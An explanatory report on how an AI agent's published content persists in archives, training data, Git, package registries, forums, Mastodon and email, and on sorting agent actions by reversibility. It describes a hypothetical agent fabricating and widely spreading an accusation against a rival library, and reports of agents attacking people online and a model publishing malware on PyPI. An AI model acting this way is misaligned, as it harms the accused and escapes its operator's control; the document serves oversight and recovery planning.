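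An agent's post on Reddit is less likely to reach the Wayback Machine than it was in 2024, but a post on the operator's own blog is as likely to be archived as before. Anyone an agent attacks on Reddit should save a copy of the post, because the Wayback Machine may not have one.

### Common Crawl

Removing a page from the Wayback Machine does not remove it from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that collects web pages in bulk and distributes them for free. In *Common Crawl as an Alternative Data Source for Website Restoration*, Archivarix, a company that rebuilds lost websites, recommends using Common Crawl to recover sites that the Wayback Machine has excluded.

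Common Crawl releases a new collection about once a month. The November 2026 collection has 2.2 billion pages. According to Common Crawl (2025), its crawler, CCBot, has more than a trillion addresses to choose from. A page picked at random would therefore have less than a 1 in 450 chance of being included. But the crawler favors sites that many others link to, so a post that causes a scandal is more likely to be included than one that nobody noticed.

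CCBot packs the pages it fetches into large files in WARC, a standard archive format. An index records which file holds each page and where in the file it starts. The lists of files are public, and Foppiano (2026) explains that adding a standard prefix to any line in them gives a download address. Nobody needs permission to download the files, so Common Crawl can't recall copies that people have already taken.

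Publishers who asked Common Crawl to remove their articles got encouraging answers. The New York Times sent a request in July 2023, and that November a spokesperson said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers in Denmark, asked in July 2024, and in December Common Crawl's lawyer told it that about 50% of its members' content "has been removed". Other publishers were told that 50%, then 70%, then 80% of their content had been removed.

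In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that large quantities of these publishers' articles were still in the archives. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Reisner checked the storage system's log of when each file was last modified and found that no content file had been modified since 2016. He also tried the search page on Common Crawl's website, the only way for a nontechnical visitor to see what the archives contain. For nytimes.com, the page returned "no captures" in every crawl from 2013 through 2022, although most of those crawls contained Times articles. It also gave false results in several crawls for more than a thousand other domains. At least one publisher had used the page and concluded that its articles were gone.

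Skrenta (2025), the foundation's executive director, replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight*. He denied lying to publishers and wrote that Common Crawl could not edit WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it filters the addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools and indexes. He said that "no captures" reflects how the indexes work, not what the foundation stores, and that nobody there had ever called removal instantaneous or complete.

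Reisner and Skrenta agree that the articles were still in the files. Skrenta's "cannot" seems too strong, though, because the foundation could write a new version of a file without a particular page and update the index to match. It might choose not to, because this would be expensive with petabytes of data, and researchers who had used the old file could no longer check their work against the same data. Skrenta's explanation also makes the lawyer's 50% hard to understand, and he didn't answer when Reisner asked where the percentages came from.

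The search page's "No captures" message reads as though CCBot had never visited the site. A tombstone, a notice that a page existed and was withdrawn, would have misled fewer people.

In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group for publishers, demanded that Common Crawl remove articles on request and forbid the use of its archive for AI. Some members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier without result, according to PPC Land (2026). News/Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl 4.29.2026* (2026) notes in a footnote that Common Crawl's terms let it remove any content at any time and for any reason.

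Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that in June another trade group, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter through its lawyer, telling Common Crawl to stop collecting and sharing its members' protected content and to remove what it already had. According to the letter, the foundation had sometimes confirmed that it was complying, but then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. The group's lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment specifically on the letter.

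Since September 2025, Common Crawl has also published a registry of the sites whose owners have sent it legal requests. Common Crawl intends the registry to alert people who use the data, but the News/Media Alliance complained that it contains no instruction not to use those sites' pages.

The operator of the neighborhood blog could ask to join the registry and could keep the site out of later crawls. If a crawl had already copied the bakery post, the post would stay in the files, and anyone who had noted its position in the index could still retrieve it.

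### Once a page is in a training set

AI developers usually filter Common Crawl before training on it. According to Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*, some keep only pages that resemble a high-quality reference set, and some drop any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. The bakery post would probably pass both filters despite being wrong, because it is fluent and polite.

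The filtered collections are separate datasets. PPC Land names Google's C4, FineWeb and DCLM, mentions more than 50 others, and reports that people have downloaded them tens of millions of times. A dataset's publisher can release a cleaned edition, as LAION, a German nonprofit, did in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links from a collection of image links after researchers found suspected child abuse material in it. People still had copies of the old edition, and models already trained on it did not change.

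Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the text it reads. The page isn't stored in any one place in the weights, so there is no file to delete. A page that appears once among billions usually leaves little trace. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that models were more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if the training data contained more copies of it, and that larger models memorized more. A model might learn nothing about the bakery from one blog post, but if fifty news sites repeated the accusation, the model could keep repeating it for as long as it was in use.

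Many chatbots can also search the web and read pages before they answer. If a chatbot finds the accusation this way, deleting or retracting the post will help once the search index is updated. If the model learned the accusation in training, changing the blog won't change the model's weights. Asking the same question with web search turned off gives a rough idea of the source, although a model can also make up an accusation it never read.

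In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, assess 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The researchers then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. Its answers leaned toward yes about two thirds of the time. Some of those claims may also have appeared in other papers, so the model didn't necessarily get them from the retracted ones, but its answers showed no sign that it had information about the retractions.

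Tools that look papers up are easier to fix. For *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), the journalist Ananya asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, which didn't require retraining a model, and when Ananya repeated the test that August, it cited only five of the papers.

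No such list of retractions exists for blog posts, so an operator has to rely on the page itself. A retraction at the top of the original page reaches any chatbot that opens it. It also gives a future model a better chance of learning that the claim was withdrawn, because a crawler collects the claim and the retraction together. If the retraction is on a separate page, a crawler may collect only one of them.

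### What machine unlearning can remove

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data. The reliable way to do this is to retrain it from scratch without the data, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the cost by dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part, and combining the models' answers. To remove one page, a developer retrains only the model trained on it, which with 20 equal parts takes at most about a twentieth of the work. Developers don't generally build large language models this way, because each model would learn from only a twentieth of the data, and large language models get much of their ability from training on all of it together.

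Methods that need less computation start with the finished model and train it a little more, for example to make the unwanted text less likely. They can stop a model from reciting a passage or answering a direct question about it, but the information is often still in the model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models that had gone through unlearning on some of the unlearned facts, then tested them on other unlearned facts that could not be worked out from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so they must have kept most of the information.

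*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that information a model has been made to unlearn can return without retraining. The researchers rounded each weight to 4 bits, a routine way to make a model run on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% after. These methods had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change.

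If a company runs the model on its own servers, outsiders can't retrain it or round its weights, so unlearning might be enough to keep its chatbot from repeating the bakery story. Unlearning is much less effective for a model whose weights people can download, because they can try to recover the information or keep using the version from before the unlearning.

A company can also filter a model's output without changing the model. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off its replies whenever it was about to write certain names, as Ars Technica reported in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT had falsely said was imprisoned for bribery. The filter kept this claim from users, but it also stopped ChatGPT from telling them the claim was false or discussing anyone else with the same name.

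## Copies in code repositories, package registries, forums and inboxes

Suppose an agent writes a small code library that reads calendar files. On Friday night it writes in the project's README that a rival library sells its users' calendars to advertisers. The agent made this up. By the time the operator reads the claim on Saturday morning, the agent has pushed the code to GitHub, published the library on a package registry, announced it on a forum and on Mastodon, and emailed 40 developers.

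Web archives and crawlers copy pages from outside, but code repositories, package registries, forums and inboxes distribute copies as part of normal use, and people rely on the old ones. A programmer traces a bug by checking earlier versions of the code, and a company's software may need a package exactly as it was three years ago.

### How Git names each version

Git, the program most projects use to track changes, stores a project as a chain of commits. Each commit records a snapshot of all the files, the author, the date, a message and the name of its parent, the commit before it. Git runs this record through a hash function, which turns any data into a short code and gives a different code if even one letter changes. Git uses that code as the commit's name.

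The calendar library has three commits. Real names are usually 40 characters long, so this table uses short invented ones.

| Commit | Original history | After removing the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Add the library | a41c, no parent | a41c, no parent |
| Add the accusation to the README | 7be0, parent a41c | Gone |
| Make the library faster | c93d, parent 7be0 | 52f8, parent a41c |

The first commit keeps its hash because nothing in it has changed. The third has to change because its snapshot includes the README with the accusation and it lists 7be0 as its parent. Git therefore creates a new commit, 52f8, with the same speed-up, a clean README and a different parent. If the agent had made 300 more commits since Friday, all 300 would get new hashes.

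The operator could instead add a fourth commit that deletes the sentence. Visitors would see a README without the accusation, and the existing commits would keep their names, but anyone could still read the accusation in the history. Wikis similarly keep earlier versions of edited pages.

Anyone who downloaded the project on Friday night normally has a clone, a copy with the full history, which still contains 7be0. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that Git's designers built these checks into commit names so that nobody could break into a server and alter the history unnoticed. The checks also expose an operator's changes. Someone with an old clone can see that its history no longer matches the repository's, and can compare the two to find the sentence the operator wanted to hide.

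GitHub warns that an old clone can also put the sentence back, if a colleague updates the clone in the usual way and then pushes it. For the calendar library, that colleague is most likely the agent, which has its own clone and may push to GitHub every hour. The operator should stop the agent and replace its clone before cleaning up the history.

### What GitHub keeps

According to GitHub, removed commits may survive in people's clones, in forks (copies of the repository under other GitHub accounts), in cached pages on GitHub under the commits' old names, and in pull requests that refer to them. On servers that companies run themselves, an administrator can clear the cached pages and pull requests, but not anyone's clone. The server cannot erase a commit while any reference to it remains, even in someone else's fork.

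If the removed material is a password, GitHub advises revoking it first, which may make the rest of the cleanup unnecessary, but there is no equivalent step for an accusation.

Deleting the whole repository may not remove its contents either. Joe Leon, in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, explains that GitHub stores a repository and its forks together as one network. When the owner of a public repository deletes it, one of the forks takes its place at the head of the network, and the original's commits stay available, including those made after the fork, which the fork's owner may never have seen. Leon's team found 40 working access keys in deleted forks of three popular repositories belonging to a large AI company. GitHub told the team that it had designed the system this way, and its documentation describes this behavior.

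Security researcher Sharon Brizinov tested the same thing on a much larger scale in 2025, in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*. He used public records of GitHub activity to identify commits that developers had tried to erase since 2020 by overwriting their project's history, then scanned them for passwords and access keys and found thousands that still worked. He reported the important ones to their owners and earned about $25,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for finding security flaws. One key gave him administrator access to every repository of Istio, a networking project used by Google and IBM. Istio's team canceled the key quickly after he reported it.

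Brizinov concluded that GitHub seems to keep erased commits forever, and he found one still there after ten years. He guessed that forks and pull requests need them. His scan counted working credentials, so it doesn't show what share of erased commits survive. It is also weak evidence of how many people would find an erased accusation. Software can recognize an access key by its format, but a false sentence about a rival library looks like any other sentence, so somebody would probably have to go looking for it.

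### Why registries limit deletion

A package registry is a site from which programmers' tools automatically download libraries. Agents can publish there too. Gooding (2026) reports in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* that an Anthropic model put malware on PyPI, the main registry for Python.

Most libraries use other libraries, so deleting one can break programs whose developers don't know they depend on it. In March 2016 a programmer removed left-pad, an 11-line JavaScript library that adds spaces to text, from the npm registry. Thousands of projects depended on it, often through several other packages, and could no longer be installed. Npm restored it within hours and then limited what authors could remove.

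PyPI had similar trouble in July 2022. The maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the project to remove the "critical" label PyPI had given it, without realizing that this would delete every earlier release too. Administrators had to restore them by hand. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024), a proposal to limit deletion on PyPI, gives this and three other examples. It also describes the dilemma of maintainers who have published a broken release. If they leave it up, new users will install it, and if they delete it, people who rely on that exact version can no longer install it from PyPI.

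Many package registries let an author mark a release as one to avoid instead of deleting it, which several registries call yanking. New projects then skip the release, while old ones can still download it. Of the 13 registries that Woodruff and Challande compared, nine restricted deletion and nine offered some form of yanking.

**npm** doesn't let anyone change a published package. Under its current policy, the author of a new package can unpublish it within 72 hours if no other package in the public registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The calendar library's operator therefore has until Monday night, provided nobody publishes a package that depends on the library first. The version number can't be reused after unpublishing, so the operator would have to publish a clean README under a new version number.

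An author who misses the deadline can deprecate the package, which leaves it available but shows a warning the author writes whenever someone downloads it. This would make a decent retraction for the calendar library. The operator could release version 1.0.1 with the same code and a clean README, then deprecate 1.0.0 with a message explaining that its claim about the rival was false. Other programs need only the code, but npm distributes it together with the README.

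**PyPI** lets owners delete a release at any time. It also lets them yank one, which PyPI's *Yanking* describes as a non-destructive alternative to deletion. Installers skip a yanked release unless a project requires exactly that version. The owner can give a reason, which PyPI shows on the release's page and passes to installers.

**crates.io**, the registry for the language Rust, used to offer only yanking. According to Rust's *cargo-yank(1)*, yanking deletes nothing and doesn't affect direct downloads or lock files, the lists in which projects record the exact versions they use. It may not be enough for problems with personal data or copyright, so package authors should contact the registry about those. Bieniek (2025), in *crates.io*, announced that owners could also delete a package in its first 72 hours. After that, they can delete it only if it has one owner, no dependents and fewer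 than 500 downloads for each month since publication.

The programming language Go has no central registry where authors upload packages, but Google runs a proxy that saves a copy of each public version when someone requests it. Binet (2021), in *how to purge invalid tags from GOPROXY?*, asked on Go's mailing list how to remove unwanted versions. Jay Conrod, who worked on Go, replied that versions usually can't be removed from the proxy, so that software keeps building even if the original repository disappears. He suggested a retract directive, a line in the project's settings file listing versions that nobody should use. JetBrains' *Retract Directive* quotes Go's documentation, which recommends the directive for versions published too early or found to have a severe problem. To retract a version, its author has to publish a higher-numbered one containing that line. Go's tools then hide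 the retracted version from people looking for updates, but projects that already use it can still download it.

Google can remove a project's code from the proxy in some cases, but it can't remove the project's entry in a public database of checksums, the hashes Go uses to check that nobody has altered a download. A participant in Carr's (2024) thread, *"go-import" is great, we need "go-delete"*, explained this and argued that the database can't hold arbitrary data. Carr disagreed, and he has a point, because each entry includes the project's name. If an agent put an insult in the name, it would stay there permanently.

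Woodruff and Challande point out that limits based on dependents let anybody prevent a package's deletion by depending on it. At the end of 2023, a package called "everything" blocked deletions across the npm registry by depending on every public package in it. Woodruff and Challande proposed that PyPI use only a 72-hour limit, except for prereleases, which owners could always delete. They withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after discussion showed that it might not be the right way to change PyPI's policy.

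### What deletion leaves behind

PyPI lets owners delete packages without restriction, but the deleted files can remain on its servers. Marshall (2026), in *Admin on Apache Org Exposed for 2.5 Years via Deleted PyPI Package*, found 150,868 packages that were gone from PyPI's website and could still retrieve 678,376 of their files from its servers. These files contained 190 working passwords and keys. PyPI told Marshall that it erases files only when someone reports personal data in them, and that deletion achieves little anyway because other sites continuously copy its packages.

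Some projects keep using the deleted files without their developers noticing. *Lock the Ghost* (2026), by the Austrian computer emergency team CERT.at, describes a package called umap, which its owner removed about two months before the start of 2026. People still downloaded its last legitimate release more than 1,000 times after January 1, mostly because their lock files pointed directly to it. The removal also freed the name, and someone else took it to try to pass off their own package as the original. The same could happen to an operator who deletes an agent's package in a hurry. Yanking every release instead would let the operator keep the name.

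The npm post *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, last updated in 2020, says that several thousand mirrors (other people's copies of the registry) receive each new package within two or three seconds. When an author unpublishes a package, npm deletes it from its own servers and notifies the mirrors, but it can't make them delete their copies.

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its programming agent, on npm with a debugging file that pointed to the program's complete source code, about 512,000 lines. Within hours, other people had saved the code in several GitHub repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic called the release a human error and withdrew it from npm, but by the time The Hacker News (2026) reported this, one public copy on GitHub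 had more than 82,000 forks. The company had made a similar mistake in February 2025, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026).

The Claude Code leak led to 8,100 copyright takedown notices, according to Jenkins (2026), *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. An operator might not be able to send such notices for copies of an agent's writing, because US copyright protects only works with a human author. The maker of the rival calendar library doesn't own the agent's accusation either, and would have to rely on defamation law or the host's rules to have copies removed.

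A mistake in a popular package could reach many people before anyone reacts, as malicious releases already have. In March 2026 attackers put two poisoned releases of LiteLLM, a popular library for connecting programs to AI models, on PyPI. They were available for about 40 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026). Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counted 119,000 downloads before PyPI blocked them, or roughly 50 a second. Between 40% and 50% of installations had not specified a version. The calendar library is new and would spread far more slowly, but an agent that maintains a popular package could do this much damage before its operator noticed.

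### Forums

On most forums the author or a moderator can delete a post, sometimes leaving a marker such as Reddit's "[deleted]", but replies that quoted the post keep the quotation. Many forums also email new posts to people who follow the thread. Discourse, a widely used forum program, waits ten minutes by default before sending these emails so that authors can fix mistakes. After that, the accusation is in the followers' inboxes. GitHub emails comments too, so when Rathbun deleted the comment with the wrong address, some people following the pull request probably still had a copy.

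Some forums limit deletion for much the same reason as npm. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, doesn't let people delete their own question once someone else's answer has an upvote, because deleting the question would also remove the other person's work.

Editing the original post to add a retraction usually sends no email, but posting a new reply usually sends one to many of the people who received the accusation. The operator should do both, since future readers may see only the original post.

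### Federated networks

Mastodon runs on thousands of independent servers, which exchange posts using a standard called ActivityPub. If the agent's account is on server A and it has followers on servers B and C, A sends a copy of the accusation to both servers when the agent posts it. If someone on B then shares the post with a follower on server D, D fetches its own copy.

If the operator deletes the post, A removes its copy and sends other servers a request to delete theirs. B deletes its copy. C may be offline, or may run software that ignores the request. D might never receive it, because A may have no record of D's copy. ActivityPub lets a server put a tombstone in place of the deleted post, but doesn't require one, so readers may simply find the post missing.

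Servers check that a deletion request comes from the author's server. Usenet, an older network of discussion groups, had weaker checks, and people forged so many cancellations that many of its servers stopped obeying them. Because servers now check where a request comes from, an operator who hosts the agent's account on their own server needs that server to send the requests. Rathbun's operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Deleting a Mastodon server before it had sent the requests would leave every outside copy in place.

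Edits travel between servers in the same way, with the same gaps. But Mastodon notifies people who shared a post when its author edits it, but not when the author deletes it. Replacing the accusation with a retraction would therefore alert the people who had spread it.

### Email

Sending an email gives the recipient's mail server a copy, and the standard for internet mail has no command for getting it back. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. Microsoft Outlook can recall a message after delivery, but only from mailboxes in the sender's own organization. The 40 developers work elsewhere, so the operator can't delete their copies.

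The operator knows whom the agent emailed, but rarely knows who has read a web page. The operator can email all 40 recipients from the same address, in the same thread, to say that the accusation was false. Anyone who was forwarded the first email won't get the correction unless a recipient forwards that too, so the operator should ask them to. This matters for agents that email strangers, as agents in the AI Village, a public experiment, have done. The agent should keep a list of recipients somewhere the operator can still read after shutting the agent down.

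The table compares the channels for an operator who acts on Saturday morning, and for one who finds out months later.

| Channel | Who can delete | What remains | Does a withdrawal notice reach earlier recipients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git repository on GitHub | The owner, with GitHub's help for cached pages and pull requests | Clones and forks | Only if they update their clone or visit the project |
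| npm | The owner for 72 hours if nothing depends on the package, later only if few people use it | Mirrors and installed copies | When they next download that version |
| PyPI | The owner at any time | Files on PyPI's servers, mirrors and installed copies | When they next install a yanked release, but not after deletion |
| crates.io | The owner for 72 hours, later only if few people use it | Installed copies, and the files themselves after a yank | Not reliably, since existing lock files keep working |
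| Go proxy | Google, in limited cases | Usually the code, and always the checksum entry | When they check for updates |
| Forum | The author or a moderator, within the site's rules | Quotations and notification emails | Usually, if they follow the thread and the notice is a new reply |
| Mastodon | The author on the home server, by request elsewhere | Copies on servers that missed or ignored the request | People who shared the post, if the author edits it |
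| Email | Each recipient, or the sender within one organization | Every delivered or forwarded copy | Yes, by a second email, except for people who got it forwarded |

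## Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An operator who knows what remains after a post is retracted from each channel can sort an agent's actions in advance by whether they can be undone. The agent can then take harmless actions freely and stop before irreversible ones. Researchers have proposed several ways to sort actions and disagree about how to classify messages to other people.

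Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, ask what an agent can do when its user changes the instructions halfway through a task. A program can always cut the agent's plans and notes back to an earlier point, because they are only text. What the agent has already done to the outside world may be harder to change. The paper divides actions into four classes:

- An idempotent action, such as reading a file, changes nothing outside the agent. (The word usually means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. That is also true of deleting a file, so "read-only" would have been clearer.)
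- An action is reversible if some second action restores the earlier state exactly. In symbols, an action *a* has an inverse *a*⁻¹, and doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ is equivalent to doing nothing. Creating a file and then deleting it is an example.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a later action can make the result acceptable under the new instructions. The agent can cancel a ticket for a fee, or follow a mistaken email with a correction.
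- An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive, as with a settled payment.

When new instructions conflict with something the agent has already done, putting it right always takes some resources if the action was compensable, and the agent cannot fully comply if it was irreversible. Zhai and colleagues prove this, but it follows directly from the definitions. In practice, a cleverer model won't help, because no model can unsend a delivered email. The designer has to give the agent different tools or have it leave irreversible steps until later.

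They also rate each task by the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with nine tools for reading and one for posting would get 0.9, however often it posted.

In their experiments, the user changed the instructions right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action. In one run, the agent had already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. With the model DeepSeek-V3, agents that went back only as far as the first conflicting action scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded 0.78 steps per run. Agents that started over scored 3.17 and discarded 11.41 steps per run.

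The tools were simulated, and a separate copy of DeepSeek scored the results against the user's new instructions. No real person received the dinner proposal, so the scores don't measure whether its recipients would have found a correction acceptable.

### Sagas and broken vases

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A database normally treats a group of changes as a transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. A long transaction can hold up shorter ones that need the same data. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other transactions could run in between. If one of the smaller transactions fails, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for those already completed.

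Suppose a travel agency's system books the last seat on a flight, can't find a hotel, and cancels the flight. By then, another customer may have seen that the flight was full and bought a train ticket. The cancellation frees the seat but does nothing for that customer. Similarly, deleting an agent's post does nothing for someone who has already read it.

A second line of work comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. An agent trained this way may break things to get a reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if the agent had done nothing. A robot that moves a vase receives a small penalty, because it can put the vase back. If it smashes the vase, the penalty is much larger, because it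 can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) describes how an agent can learn which actions are irreversible without anyone labeling them. The agent practices putting pairs of past events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, something irreversible probably happens between them.

Both methods depend on which parts of the world the agent takes into account. An agent that observes only a web page, where posts appear and disappear, would probably learn that posting is reversible, because the page doesn't show what readers remember.

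### Five classes and three conditions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a five-class scheme that takes readers into account and suggests a rule for the agent in each class.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state before any outsider sees the change | Committing a file in Git on the operator's machine | Act, then notify |
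| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that gives an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that holds a draft | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No known action is enough | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without approval |

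A change can be reversed exactly only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the party that made the change can already restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An agent that saves a copy of a private draft and then edits the draft meets all three conditions. If a colleague has since locked the file, the agent fails the second condition. If the draft was on a public page and someone read it, even an agent with a perfect backup fails the third.

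People publish content for others to see, so a successful publication always fails the third condition. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterward. Deleting it restores the server to its earlier state but doesn't undo what readers have learned. Under their scheme, an operator can move some other actions to a lower class, for example by arranging a backup first, but can't do this for disclosures.

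Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Their view of publishing is closer to Waghmare and Sufi's. In one of Zhai and colleagues' test tasks, an agent writes a report, emails it to reviewers and an editor, and then publishes it. They label the two emails compensable and the publication irreversible. One good reason to treat them differently is that the agent can send a correction to everyone it emailed.

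### Three hard cases

Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a post is R4 even if the operator deletes it before anyone loads it. They class an action on the assumption that it succeeds as requested, and a successful publication reaches outsiders. By the definition in *Revisable by Design*, the same post seems reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. But the agent needs a class before it posts, when it can't know how soon somebody will load the page. If nobody loaded it before the deletion, the operator was lucky, and the agent should still need approval to publish the next post.

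The operator may also find it hard to confirm that nobody saw the post. Someone who runs their own web server can check its log of visits, but GitHub Pages doesn't give site owners one. Even if a log showed no visits to the page, someone could have cloned the repository behind it.

An agent can normally revert its own wiki edit, because the wiki has recorded the earlier text. An agent that editors have blocked, like TomWikiAssist, can't, so it fails the second condition. Even if the agent reverts the edit within a minute and the page reads as it did before, the page's history will contain both the edit and the revert. An operator who calls wiki edits reversible should therefore say whether the history counts as part of the state to be restored. Waghmare and Sufi faced a similar question when they tested Git, and chose to compare the files, the latest commit and any pending changes but ignore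 Git's internal logs.

Readers may also have seen the edit during that minute, and people who watch the page may have received an alert. If a change sends notifications only as a side effect, Waghmare and Sufi classify it by whether the change itself is recoverable. That rule works for moving a page to another folder on a company wiki, but people add text to Wikipedia for the public to read, so R4 seems the better fit there. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

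R4 would also cover an edit that fixes a comma. The classes measure only whether someone can undo an action, so an operator has to judge separately how much harm the action could do.

Reverting an agent's edit can erase another person's work if they have edited the page since the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. In all eight tests where another person had edited the file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's work. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a similar Git test, the undo command removed a colleague's later commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

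When an agent posts a false accusation and the operator corrects it the next day, *Revisable by Design* treats the correction as compensation if the result is acceptable under the user's instructions. An operator who is satisfied with the correction has therefore compensated for the accusation, whatever the accused person thinks. Waghmare and Sufi's R2 has the same weakness, because the party on whose authority the agent acts decides what is acceptable. This is reasonable for a canceled ticket, where the operator pays the fee, but a false accusation mainly harms the accused person, who has no say under either scheme.

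Some readers will never see the correction, and Thorson found that even those who accept it may still think less of the accused. It therefore seems right to class publishing an accusation as irreversible, as both papers would. But Waghmare and Sufi define R4 as covering consequences that nobody can recall or compensate, which is too strong here because a prompt correction does help some readers, and the operator still owes one.

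### What turns on the class

The suggested rule would let the operator approve a budget of, say, ten forum comments a day without reading them if posting a comment were R2, but it requires a person to approve each one if posting is R4. Rathbun's operator had in effect given the agent an unlimited budget. But the software that Waghmare and Sufi released requires approval for R2, R3 and R4 actions by default, so the choice between R2 and R4 makes no difference until an operator changes the settings.

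The two papers also use their classes at different times. Waghmare and Sufi's software checks an action's class before the action, to decide whether to ask a person. The method in *Revisable by Design* uses the class after the user has changed the instructions, to decide what the agent should repair. Assuming that nobody can take a post back is safer before the agent posts, but afterward the same assumption could lead the agent to skip a helpful correction.

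A designer can avoid this by recording both how much approval each tool needs and what to do if an action goes wrong. An email tool might require approval every time and include an instruction to send any correction to the same recipients.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends planning recovery before the agent starts work, and seeking more evidence and independent review for actions that are harder to repair. It also recommends describing an undo by its consequences instead of by the command that runs, because "reverting a local file does not retract a release".

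The wording on screen also matters. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback window for agents that operate ordinary software. The window previews which steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't remedy, so users don't assume everything is reversible. For a blog post, a button labeled "Remove from my website" would be more accurate than "Undo".

### Testing the classes

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115, or 21%, in R4. Only 18 were in R2, the class in which an agent could be given a budget for correctable mistakes.

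These figures count tools, not how often agents use them. Agents may call a few harmless tools constantly, and Anthropic has estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible.

The protocol already lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes and compared 481 tools. The results differed for 118 of them, partly because no label marks an action as compensable.

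It is unclear how many of the classes are right. AI helped draft them, and the only reviewer was Sufi, one of the two authors. He rated 148 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. His ratings matched the original classes for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. Agreement across all 536 tools would probably be higher, because he reviewed every tool in R1 and R2, where matches were rare.

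Sufi agreed with 30 of the 34 R4 labels he checked, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels. He moved the other 30 R1 tools to higher classes, partly because he made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could undo it. An operator can probably rely more on the R4 labels than on labels that mark an action as restorable.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see where their software would have asked for approval. The runs came from two public benchmarks and used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now well out of date. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have stopped the agent 1,904 times, or about once every five tool calls. Of the 770 runs in which the agent had originally completed its task, only 119 would have finished without being stopped.

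A much simpler rule, asking before every action that writes something, would have stopped the agent 1,895 times, so sorting actions into classes did not save the operator any interruptions.

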